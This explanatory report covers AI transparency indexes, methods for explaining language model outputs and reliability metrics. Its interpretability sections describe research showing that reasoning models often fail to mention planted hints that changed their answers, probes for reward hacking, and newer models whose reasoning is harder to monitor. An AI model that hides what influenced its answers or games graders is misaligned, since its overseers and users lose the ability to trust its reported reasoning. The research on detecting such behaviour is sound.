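Most people who look for information about a model will find a model card or system card before an index. Developers publish a model card with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits. A system card also covers the product around the model, such as its filters and usage rules. For the most capable models, much of the system card usually concerns safety tests.

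These documents are more informative about risks than about how the developer made the model. OpenAI earned 60% of the points for risks and 80% for safeguards built into the model, but none for the properties of its training data, computing power or basic model information, such as size and architecture. Anthropic's results were similar. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies earned no points for model information, although many of them publish cards or technical reports.

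Developers decide what a card covers, and later cards can cover less. OpenAI's card for GPT-4 explained how human reviewers and automated classifiers enforced its usage policies, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. The corresponding passage for o3, a later model, says only that the model can refuse to make an image if the request may break the rules.

Developers also decide what to publish and when. Google released its model card for Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. Anyone who has to choose a model before its card comes out, such as a pharmacist, must do so without that information. Meta published a card for Llama 4 but no technical report.

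### Missing benchmark results

Even a long model card may not help readers compare two models. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index checked which results developers had reported for seven leading models on nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible AI benchmarks. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible responsible AI results, and three of those five were for one model, Claude Opus 4.5.

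A developer may have run tests even where its cell is empty. Stanford HAI notes that leading companies run their own safety evaluations but seldom report results on a common set of benchmarks that outsiders could use to compare models. The nine responsible-AI benchmarks may also be the wrong ones. One dates from 2021 and several from 2024, and a developer could reasonably prefer a newer test. A single fairness benchmark probably couldn't serve every use, because a measure that suits a hiring tool may be useless in a clinic.

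If each company uses different tests, buyers can't tell whose model is safer, however much the companies publish. Even three or four shared tests would help buyers more than longer model cards would.

### The Openness Index

The AI Index also reports scores from the Openness Index, which comes from Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models. It rates individual models, with an emphasis on whether outsiders can use, study and rebuild them. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* describes six components, each scored from 0 to 3:

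- access to the model's weights, and the licence for using them
- access to the training data, and its licence
- disclosure of the training method, and the release and licensing of the code

The two data components are averages over the initial training and the later training. The total is then put on a scale of 100:

score = 100 × points ÷ 18

In Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index*, Olmo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, gets full marks for everything except the licence on its data, where it gets 1 out of 3. Its total is 16 points, or a score of 89. In early December 2026, it shared the top score with a few other models, including Apertus from the Swiss AI Initiative. OpenAI's o3 was among the lowest, with one point, or a score of 6.

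Stanford HAI mistakenly reports these scores as between 2 and 16 "out of 100" for most leading models. Those figures are raw points out of 18. On the 100-point scale they are about 11 and 89, so the best models are far more open than the AI Index suggests.

The two indexes can rate the same model very differently. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, OpenAI scored 35 for o3, slightly ahead of Meta, even though anyone can download Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI earned many of its points for risk tests and usage policies, neither of which counts in the Openness Index. The Openness Index gives up to half its points for licences and code, so it is useful to a researcher who wants to rebuild a model or a company that wants to run one on its own computers, but of little use to a pharmacist looking for error rates.

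Both indexes show that downloadable models often come with little information about their training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. But the high scores for Olmo and Apertus show that developers can publish this information.

### Full marks for a poor model

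A company can score highly on transparency even if its model performs badly. For the indicator on risk evaluation, IBM reported results for seven kinds of harm, ranging from 0.81 for leaking personal information to 0.87 for deception, where higher is better. It would have earned the same point if the results had been much lower. IBM's transparency score of 95 is therefore no reason to think that its model is safer than that of Anthropic, which scored 46.

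The index is meant to measure only transparency. Disclosure is supposed to inform buyers, who can go elsewhere if they see a result of 0.41. But reporting a single score encourages people to read it as a grade for the company. The index also gives every indicator the same weight, so publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing a risk evaluation.

### Statements that nobody checks

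Wan and colleagues judged whether a company had stated the required information, but they do not describe checking whether it was true. For example, IBM says its Granite 3 8B model cost $10 million, including $4 million for processing data, and outsiders have no good way to check that. Wan and colleagues scored Granite 3.3, but the risk results they quote from IBM's report are for Granite 3.0.

Companies can also tailor their reports to the checklist. In 2025 the researchers gave them an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples. The examples made the reports easier to compare, but also made points easier to earn for a company willing to do the paperwork. IBM and Google have partnerships with the Stanford centres behind the index, which Wan and colleagues disclose and say did not affect the scores. The researchers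 publish every company's report, so readers can check the scores themselves.

Specific statements are easier to disprove than vague ones, and a company that publishes a false figure risks being exposed by a former employee or a court. On some indicators, companies also earn points for evidence that outsiders can test. For reproducibility, a company must release the code and prompts behind its evaluations. Two companies did this for capabilities, one for risks and none for safeguards. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers of a company's report cannot tell whether a high test score means only that the model had already seen the answers.

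### Security and trade secrets

Companies give reasons for withholding information. Anthropic answered 27 indicators with a standard sentence about protecting its competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons, saying that details of its training data could help people poison that data by planting harmful material in it, and that exact figures for computing power could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models.

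Wan and colleagues reply that companies differ too much in how much they disclose for outside pressures to explain what they withhold. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues think disclosure at this level does little or no harm to security.

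That reply is a stronger answer to blanket refusals than to Google's specific worries. A general description of security measures is much less sensitive than a full account of how to train a leading model. IBM also has less to lose by publishing its methods than a company whose business depends on having the most capable model. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

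They also point to a non-security reason for keeping training data secret. Copyright holders are suing several developers, and a published list of sources could serve as evidence. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

Companies could address many of the real security concerns by disclosing sensitive details confidentially to auditors or regulators, as some laws now require. This would keep the details from competitors and attackers, but also from the public, so the pharmacist would have to rely on the auditor's word.

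## How are explanations of a language model produced and tested?

Researchers explain an LLM's output from the outside, by changing the input or asking the model for reasons, or from the inside, by analysing the numbers its network computes. No method yet gives a complete account of why a large model produced an answer. The most convincing tests alter an input word or an internal feature and observe how the output changes. Such tests show that the written reasoning of recent models often leaves out information that influenced the answer.

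| Kind of explanation | What researchers start from | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| Input attribution | A prompt and one output | A score for how much each input word mattered |
| The model's own explanation | A request for reasons, or the reasoning a model writes before its answer | Ordinary prose |
| Probe | Internal activity, plus examples with labels for one concept | A score for whether that concept is present |
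| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity without labels | A list of active features, which still need names |
| Circuit tracing | The features active on one prompt | A diagram of which features influenced which |
| Translation into text | Internal activity | A description in ordinary language |

*Explainability of Large Language Models* distinguishes local explainability, which explains particular outputs, from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings. Circuit tracing belongs to both, because it examines the inner workings behind a single output.

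### Why a convincing explanation can be wrong

In the example of the 180-milligram dose, the model might have produced the figure through a word association with "toddler" rather than by multiplying 15 by 12. Most parents would find the multiplication much more convincing, so readers can't find the faithful explanation by picking the most plausible one.

LLMs that act as judges have the same difficulty. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had an LLM read written reasoning and decide whether it was faithful. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful examples, so guessing scores 50%. In tests with Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, the judge averaged 57.5% over five datasets and scored 44% on a set of hard biology questions.

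### Which input words mattered?

The simplest attribution method deletes one input word at a time and records how far the probability of the output falls. If a model gives "180" a probability of 0.90 and deleting the child's weight lowers this to 0.20, the weight scores 0.70. The method fails when the prompt repeats information. If the parent mentions the weight twice, deleting either mention alone leaves the probability at 0.90, so both mentions score zero even though the answer depends on the weight.

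SHAP, a widely used attribution method, handles repetition by averaging a word's effect over different combinations of the other words. Here, the first mention adds 0.70 when the second is missing and nothing when it is present, so its score is the average, 0.35. The second mention gets the same score, and together they account for the full 0.70. Trying every combination takes a lot of computation, because 20 words have more than a million, so in practice the software tries only a sample.

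Researchers can check an attribution by deleting all the words it cites, or by deleting everything else:

comprehensiveness = *p*(output given the full prompt) − *p*(output given the prompt without the cited words)

sufficiency = *p*(output given the full prompt) − *p*(output given only the cited words)

Suppose an attribution consists of the phrases "15 milligrams per kilogram" and "12 kilograms". Deleting these phrases lowers the probability of "180" from 0.90 to 0.15, and this drop of 0.75 is the comprehensiveness score. Keeping only these phrases lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80, and this drop of 0.10 is the sufficiency score. Both scores are good because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency, despite its name, should be low. Another attribution might consist only of the word "toddler". If the probability is 0.88 without that word and 0.05 with that word alone, comprehensiveness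 is 0.02 and sufficiency is 0.85, so the attribution fails both tests.

An attribution that cited the entire prompt would have a perfect sufficiency score of zero, so testers must limit how many words it may cite. More seriously, deleting words leaves broken text unlike most of what the model learned from. The probability may fall because the prompt no longer makes sense, even if the model did not rely on the missing words.

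Attribution is also less informative for LLMs than it was for older systems that only classified text. A one-page answer contains hundreds of words, each with its own set of scores for how much each part of the input influenced it. Even when the answer is a single number, the scores show that 15 and 12 in the input mattered, but not whether the network multiplied them.

### Testing the model's own reasons

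An LLM can give reasons for an answer after producing it, and reasoning models write out steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. These explanations are easy to produce and read, but they may not describe what the network did.

Counterfactual simulatability measures whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour. Someone reads the explanation and predicts what the model will output for altered versions of the question:

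counterfactual simulatability = correct predictions ÷ all predictions

If the model multiplies the weight by 15, as the explanation says, it should output 150 for a child of 10 kilograms, 210 for 14 kilograms and 240 for 16 kilograms. If it outputs 150, 180 and 180 instead, only the first prediction is right, so the score is one in three and the explanation was misleading.

Anyone who knows the correct doses can predict a competent model's answers without reading its explanation, so a high prediction score is weak evidence that the explanation helped. Testers therefore need a comparison group who predict without seeing the explanation, and only the difference between the groups' scores measures how much it helped. The better the model, the smaller this difference can be. Vague explanations are also hard to test, because a statement such as "I considered the child's weight" doesn't support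 any particular prediction.

Researchers can also test a model's written reasoning by altering it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased steps, then checked whether the answer changed. If a tester changes "15 × 12" to "15 × 20" and the model still answers 180, the written multiplication probably didn't produce the answer. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though, because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Lanham and colleagues found that smaller models often reasoned more faithfully than larger ones, possibly because a more capable model has less need to write out the steps of an easy problem. The models they tested are now old, but that possible reason still applies.

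### Planting a hint

Another test gives the model a reason for its answer that the researchers already know about. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted option

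*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarizes the main results of *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 study in which Anthropic researchers used this test. When a hint had changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Unfaithful reasoning was usually longer than faithful reasoning. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rate at which models mentioned hints a little, then stopped helping.

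Young repeated the experiment on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions on academic subjects and hints that all pointed to wrong answers. Five kinds of hint used text, and these changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second method, Young searched for telltale words such as "professor" and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three other LLMs.

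| Hint | Switches | Faithful, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Faithful, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
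| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude Sonnet 4 judged 69.7% of all cases faithful, and the second method 82.6%. Their results differ most for the professor's hint, which has the highest faithfulness rate under one method and the second lowest under the other. The word search counts any matching mention of the professor as faithful, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on the professor's opinion. Young's conclusion that social pressure produces the least faithful reasoning therefore holds under only one of the two methods.

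The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained only about 7% of the variation. Young concludes that a model's family and training matter more than its size, but the evidence that family matters is weak. Six of the nine families had only one model in the study, and within each of the other three, the models' rates differed by 12, 15 and 24 percentage points.

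These rates may be somewhat too low, because Young counted every switch to the hinted option as an effect of the hint. A model that changed its answer for another reason would sometimes pick that option by chance, and its reasoning would look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint it hadn't used.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer that a user reads. A simple word search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning, so the omission doesn't show that they suppressed the hint in particular. Still, users who see only the answer would get no warning that a planted suggestion had decided it.

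### What newer models do

In system cards for several of its 2025 models, Anthropic reported that hint tests were no longer useful because the models rarely followed hints. A 2026 post, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, contradicts this. It describes an experiment that an automated research system at Redwood Research ran under human direction on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. All of them sometimes followed hints. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a wrong option marked with a black square in 24% of eligible cases, although nothing in the prompt explained the square. The post's author is about 85% confident that its basic conclusions are accurate.

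All 30 models reasoned more faithfully when they followed a wrong hint than when they followed a correct one, with a median gap of 34 points. Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design, which gave correct hints only on questions that a model had first got wrong. A model may solve such a question on a second attempt without using the hint. Leaving out questions that the model could solve unaided reduced the gap to 19 points, but every model still showed a gap. Young describes a similar result from an earlier study of DeepSeek-R1 on logic puzzles, where the model reported 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

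Reasoning mentions wrong hints more often than correct ones, which is mildly reassuring because people most need an explanation when something has misled a model. Young's rates probably overstate how often reasoning mentions what influenced the model, because they all come from wrong hints.

GPT-5 was fairly faithful in the Redwood experiment, but the GPT-5.6 models, the newest from OpenAI in the experiment, rarely mentioned the hints they followed. They also followed wrong hints more often than most models did. OpenAI shows outsiders only a summary of these models' reasoning, as do Google and, for its newer models, Anthropic. A hint missing from the summary might still appear in the full reasoning, but outside researchers can't check this, which makes the explanations harder to test.

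### How much depends on the judge

Estimates for the same model vary widely. The 2025 study reported 39% faithfulness for DeepSeek-R1, and Young reported 74.8%. Young's hints were more explicit, and the model may have changed, but the choice of judge probably explains much of the difference. When the Redwood system used Claude 3 Opus, a judge from about the same period as the 2025 study, its result for DeepSeek-R1 was close to that study's 39%. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, measured faithfulness was much higher for the same reasoning.

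In one disputed case, a law question came with a planted label that gave the answer as B. DeepSeek-R1 worked through the law, noted that the label gave B, and added "so I should align with that". Claude 3 Opus judged that the answer depended on the label, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged that DeepSeek-R1 would have reached B anyway. The test includes only cases where the model had chosen a different option without the label, which is some evidence against Claude Opus 4.8's judgment. Running the question many times without the label would test this better than asking another judge.

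Even with a perfect judge, the test shows only whether the model's reasoning mentions one influence that the researchers planted. The reasoning could mention every hint and still omit a bias from training that nobody thought to test for.

### Finding concepts in internal activity

Inside an LLM, each layer of the network turns every piece of text into a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The numbers mean nothing to a human reader. A probe is a small classifier that learns to recognise one concept in them:

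score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation, and *w* and *b* are numbers that researchers fit to labelled examples. The function σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a probability. For example, researchers might collect activations from true and false statements and fit a probe to distinguish them.

*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which is when a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire built probes to detect this signal. Detecting it does not show that it causes reward hacking, because a probe can find information that is present in the network but plays no part in the output.

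Probes may also work on one kind of text and fail on another. Wang and colleagues trained probes to recognise unfaithful reasoning from Qwen3's activation at the last part of its reasoning. Their balanced accuracy was 82% on one dataset but only 52% on the biology questions, where guessing would give 50%.

Researchers have to decide in advance what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need this decision. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation from a small number of them:

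*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a feature's direction and each *f* is its strength, which is zero for most features at any moment. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the use of too many features. If training works well, each feature responds to something recognisable, such as legal language or a particular city.

The features come without names, and there can be millions of them, too many for people to study by hand. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, from the research group EleutherAI, describes software that has an LLM write a label for each feature and then scores the labels. A useful label should let someone predict which new passages will activate the feature. Even with good labels, the dictionary may lack a feature for a concept that mattered. The list of active features will then omit that concept, and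 a reader can't easily notice the omission.

### Tracing a circuit

A list of active features shows what information is present but not what the network does with it. Researchers use circuit tracing to try to connect the features into steps. They replace parts of the network with a simpler stand-in made of features, run one prompt, and calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. They discard the weak connections and draw the rest as a diagram.

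If the diagram for the dose question connected features for 15 and 12 to features involved in multiplication, and those to the output 180, it would support the written explanation. A strong direct connection from a "toddler" feature to 180 would count against it.

The stand-in never behaves exactly like the original network, so some of the influence on the output remains unexplained. Each diagram also covers only one prompt, and the model might process a different wording of the same question differently. A single diagram can contain so many features that researchers have to group them by hand, and they may group them in a way that fits the explanation they expected.

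### Changing a feature and watching the output

The best protection against false explanations is to intervene in the network itself. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong answers when a statement before the question suggested that the user would use the answer to do harm. On a dataset of 129 two-option questions, adding the statement reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 48.1%.

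Researchers found that some of the model's internal features associated with harm and refusal combined to reduce its attention to the correct option. They traced the effect to a single refusal feature and changed its strength. This should have made little difference if their explanation was wrong, but accuracy rose to 93%.

That is much stronger evidence than a plausible label on a feature. The intervention recovered 45 of the 52 percentage points the model had lost, so the explanation covers most of the effect. The result concerns one narrow behaviour in an old model, and Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat it like preliminary findings from a lab meeting. The test also used multiple-choice questions, which make success unusually easy to judge. It would be harder to say what counts as success for an explanation of a long medical answer.

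### Translating internal activity into text

Several research teams have tried to explain a model's activations in sentences, rather than with the score a probe returns or the list of features a sparse autoencoder returns. *LatentQA* describes training an LLM to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. This training requires examples where researchers already know what the activation represents, which limits what the LLM can learn to report.

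Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for such examples by using two copies of the model under study. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. The researchers at Anthropic measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

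FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions miss a substantial part of the activation.

A description that allows accurate reconstruction can still contain false claims about the text the model has read. For example, when a passage refers to a historical dynasty, the description may include a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right even when the details are wrong, and that claims repeated over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. Users therefore have to read the descriptions for themes, which is reasonable for generating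 ideas but a weak basis for a firm conclusion about one answer.

The researchers tested the descriptions on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a first line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The description of the activation between the lines already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested the model represented the rhyme in advance. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

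The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were clumsy. The successes still show that the description captured something the model used. The failures are harder to interpret, because the plan might be spread over several layers or words, or the second copy might have reconstructed the activation badly.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, an explanation tool's descriptions suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to inspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with responses still in the original language. People could confirm this cause without trusting the tool, which makes the case more persuasive.

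### Comparing written reasoning with internal activity

Internal methods can also help to test a model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues' method, VERITAS, uses the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into words that it makes the model more likely to produce. To build the lens, researchers calculate how small changes in one layer would affect the final layer, and average the effects over a large amount of text. They then apply this average to a particular activation and use the model's output step to convert the result into a ranking of words.

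Wang and colleagues collected pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and looked for words that distinguished their activations. Faithful reasoning stayed closer to words about the context of the question, and words about checking became more prominent towards the end. Unfaithful reasoning moved away from the context words early and was closer to words for explaining and reporting. A simple classifier used these patterns, and how they changed from layer to layer, to label new reasoning as faithful or unfaithful.

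VERITAS averaged 74.9% balanced accuracy with Qwen3, compared with 57.5% for the LLM judge and about 64% for a probe at the end of the reasoning. (The paper's headline gains of 28.4% over judges and 16.0% over probes are relative, so they look larger than the percentage-point differences.) This is good evidence that activations contain information about faithfulness that the text alone doesn't reveal. But an average error rate of about one in four is far too high for deciding whether to believe a particular explanation, and the classifier will have learned any mistakes in its training labels.

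Researchers are still refining the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the text add noise to the average. They grouped similar activations, calculated a separate average for each group and mostly discarded the groups that gave poor results. In their tests, the improved lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Results from the original lens may therefore partly reflect this noise.

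### Interpretability in December 2026

Two leading teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it could measure its progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team once aimed mainly to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts work together. It now gives more attention to safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

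Language models' written reasoning may be getting less informative about how they reach their answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. When a model solves more of a problem internally, its chain of thought can be entirely true and still leave out most of what produced the answer.

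Tools that translate activations into text are the obvious way to fill this gap. Anthropic already uses them in monitoring, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. This caution is sensible because the tools sometimes invent details. The tools' descriptions are most useful when researchers can check them in another way, as they did with the training data behind the Russian replies.

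The field also has no good way to tell whether explanations are improving. The hint tests suggest that the standardised data Stanford HAI found missing would be hard to collect. Comparing results from year to year would require the same questions, hints and judge, as well as access to each model's full reasoning, which the companies with the most capable models no longer provide.

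## How is reliability measured?

Researchers measure several aspects of an LLM's reliability separately, since no single number covers them all. They test how often the model is right, whether it is right every time it repeats a task, whether rewording the question changes the result, whether its confidence matches its accuracy, and how bad its failures are. By mid-2026, models were much more accurate than those of 2024, and their stated confidence was a better guide to whether they were right, but they had improved less at succeeding every time they repeated a task.

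| Part of reliability | Question about the child's dose | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the answer 180 milligrams? | Share of answers that are right |
| Repeated success | Is it 180 every time? | Share of tasks on which every run succeeds |
| Robustness to wording | Is it still 180 if the parent rephrases the question? | Accuracy on reworded questions ÷ accuracy on the originals |
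| Confidence calibration | When the model states 90% confidence, is it right 90% of the time? | Expected calibration error |
| Bounded failure | Is a wrong answer 185 or 1,800? | Frequency of failures, weighted by severity |

### Average accuracy and engineering reliability

Accuracy describes a single use, but engineers are interested in performance over a whole period of use. If parents ask a model with 99% accuracy for medicine doses 100 times over a winter, the chance that all 100 answers are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

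Engineers define reliability much as ISO does, but express it as a probability. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, what people will ask of the system and how often, and the conditions in which it will run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that nobody can yet specify these for LLM agents. An agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule, users can ask for almost anything, and the software and data around the agent keep changing. The researchers therefore measure behaviours that matter in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, and treat this as a first step towards the engineering definition.

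Reliability is easier to measure for a narrow product. A pharmacy whose chatbot answers only dosing questions could define any wrong dose as a failure, log the questions, and retest the model whenever it changes. It could then estimate a failure rate much as an engineer would.

Showing that a model rarely fails takes many tests. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests in a row, so 300 passes are only fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Equally good evidence for a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 passes in a row. US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, a rate that no benchmark could come close to demonstrating.

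### Being right every time

Pass@*k* is the share of tasks a model completes at least once in *k* tries, and pass^*k* is the share it completes in all *k* tries. If a model is right 90% of the time and each try is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 1, but its chance of succeeding all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

Pass@*k*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, suits a programmer who can run every attempt through automatic checks and keep one that works. An airline's refund agent gets only one attempt per customer, so pass^*k*, the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, is a better measure. Quoting pass@8 for such an agent would overstate its reliability.

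The 43% depends on independence, and real failures are often not independent. A model may fail on the same hard tasks every time and succeed on all the rest:

| Two models with 90% accuracy | pass@8 | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails at random on 10% of tries at any task | Almost 100% | 43% | 0.64 |
| Always fails on the same 10% of tasks | 90% | 90% | 1 |

Accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that always fails on the same tasks from one whose failures vary. The first is much easier to manage, because its owner can find those tasks and give them to a person.

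The last column is a measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. They run each task several times, calculate the share of successful runs *p*, and average this over all tasks:

outcome consistency = average of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the runs all succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. With five runs, four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails every task every time therefore gets a perfect 1. An agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 with five runs per task, not 0, because on some tasks four or all five runs would have the same result by chance.

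Consistency is desirable when a model answers questions about doses or refunds, but not in every task. Someone who asks repeatedly for birthday party ideas would be poorly served by a model that gave the same five each time.

### Rewording the question

Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task and calculated

prompt robustness = accuracy on the paraphrases ÷ accuracy on the originals

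with a maximum of 1. A model that gets 80% of the original tasks right and 72% of the reworded ones scores 0.90.

This ratio can miss changes in individual results. A model that got 80 of 100 questions right in both versions would score 1, even if rewording made 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. Comparing the two versions question by question would reveal these 40 changes. Paraphrases can also change a task's meaning slightly, in which case a different answer may be correct.

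The researchers also tested how agents cope with technical problems. They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. Most models scored near the maximum on these tests, but they differed considerably in how well they handled reworded instructions, such as "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". This is odd, because a failed database call is a real obstacle and rewording an instruction doesn't change the task. The high scores may mean that the technical faults were too easy to handle.

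### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

An unreliable model is less dangerous if it gives a warning when it is likely to be wrong. To test this, researchers ask for a confidence rating with each answer, sort the answers into bins by confidence, and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. If a model states 90% confidence on 100 answers and 70 are right, the gap for that bin is 0.20. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

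ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose the same model states 60% confidence on another 300 answers and 180 of them are right. The gap for these answers is zero, so the ECE is 100/400 × 0.20, or 0.05. This is low even though the model is badly overconfident on the answers that people are most likely to act on without checking. *CalibraRL* (2026), which proposes a training method for models that look up documents, reports a much worse ECE of 0.318, mostly from overconfidence. Many of the wrong answers came with confidence above 80%.

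A low ECE also doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence scores help users find its errors. Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 answers right. Model A assigns 70% confidence to every answer, so its ECE is zero, but its scores don't show which 30 answers are wrong. Model B assigns 95% to every right answer and 30% to every wrong one. Its ECE is worse, at 0.125, but a user who checked only the low-confidence answers would catch every mistake.

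Researchers therefore also measure discrimination by pairing every right answer with every wrong one and calculating the share of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence. For Model B the share is 100%, while for Model A every pair is a tie. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and Model A scores 0.21 and Model B about 0.03.

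Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after finishing each task. Calibration had clearly improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination had improved on one of the two benchmarks but not on the other, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. A company that wants to automate the safer cases and send the rest to staff needs discrimination more than calibration, so it would overestimate the improvement if it looked only at calibration.

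### How refusals change a ranking

A model can also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. How a test scores abstentions can decide which model wins. Here are two imaginary models on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Right minus wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 20 | 100% |
| Model D | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 40 | 20% |

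Model C is more accurate, but Model D scores higher when each wrong answer loses a point. The two models tie when the penalty is a third of a point, and Model C leads when it is smaller. The right penalty depends on the use. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does almost no harm, while a wrong dose could justify a penalty of hundreds of points.

The last column follows the definition that Artificial Analysis uses for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did *not* get right:

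hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + declined or partly answered)

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model that got 90 of 100 questions right, got nine wrong and declined to answer one would have a rate of 90%. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index reports rates for 26 models, ranging from 22% for xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta to 94% for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model from OpenAI.

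For the same reason, Stanford HAI is wrong to suggest that a low rate may mean a model has more knowledge. The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it mainly shows what the model does when it lacks the answer. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the second-lowest rate (26%), while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 had 61% despite being one of the three strongest models overall. The benchmark's main index is a better summary because it subtracts wrong answers from right ones and counts abstentions as zero. It can also be gamed to a limited extent, since a model that declined every question would score zero, ahead of any model with more wrong answers than right ones.

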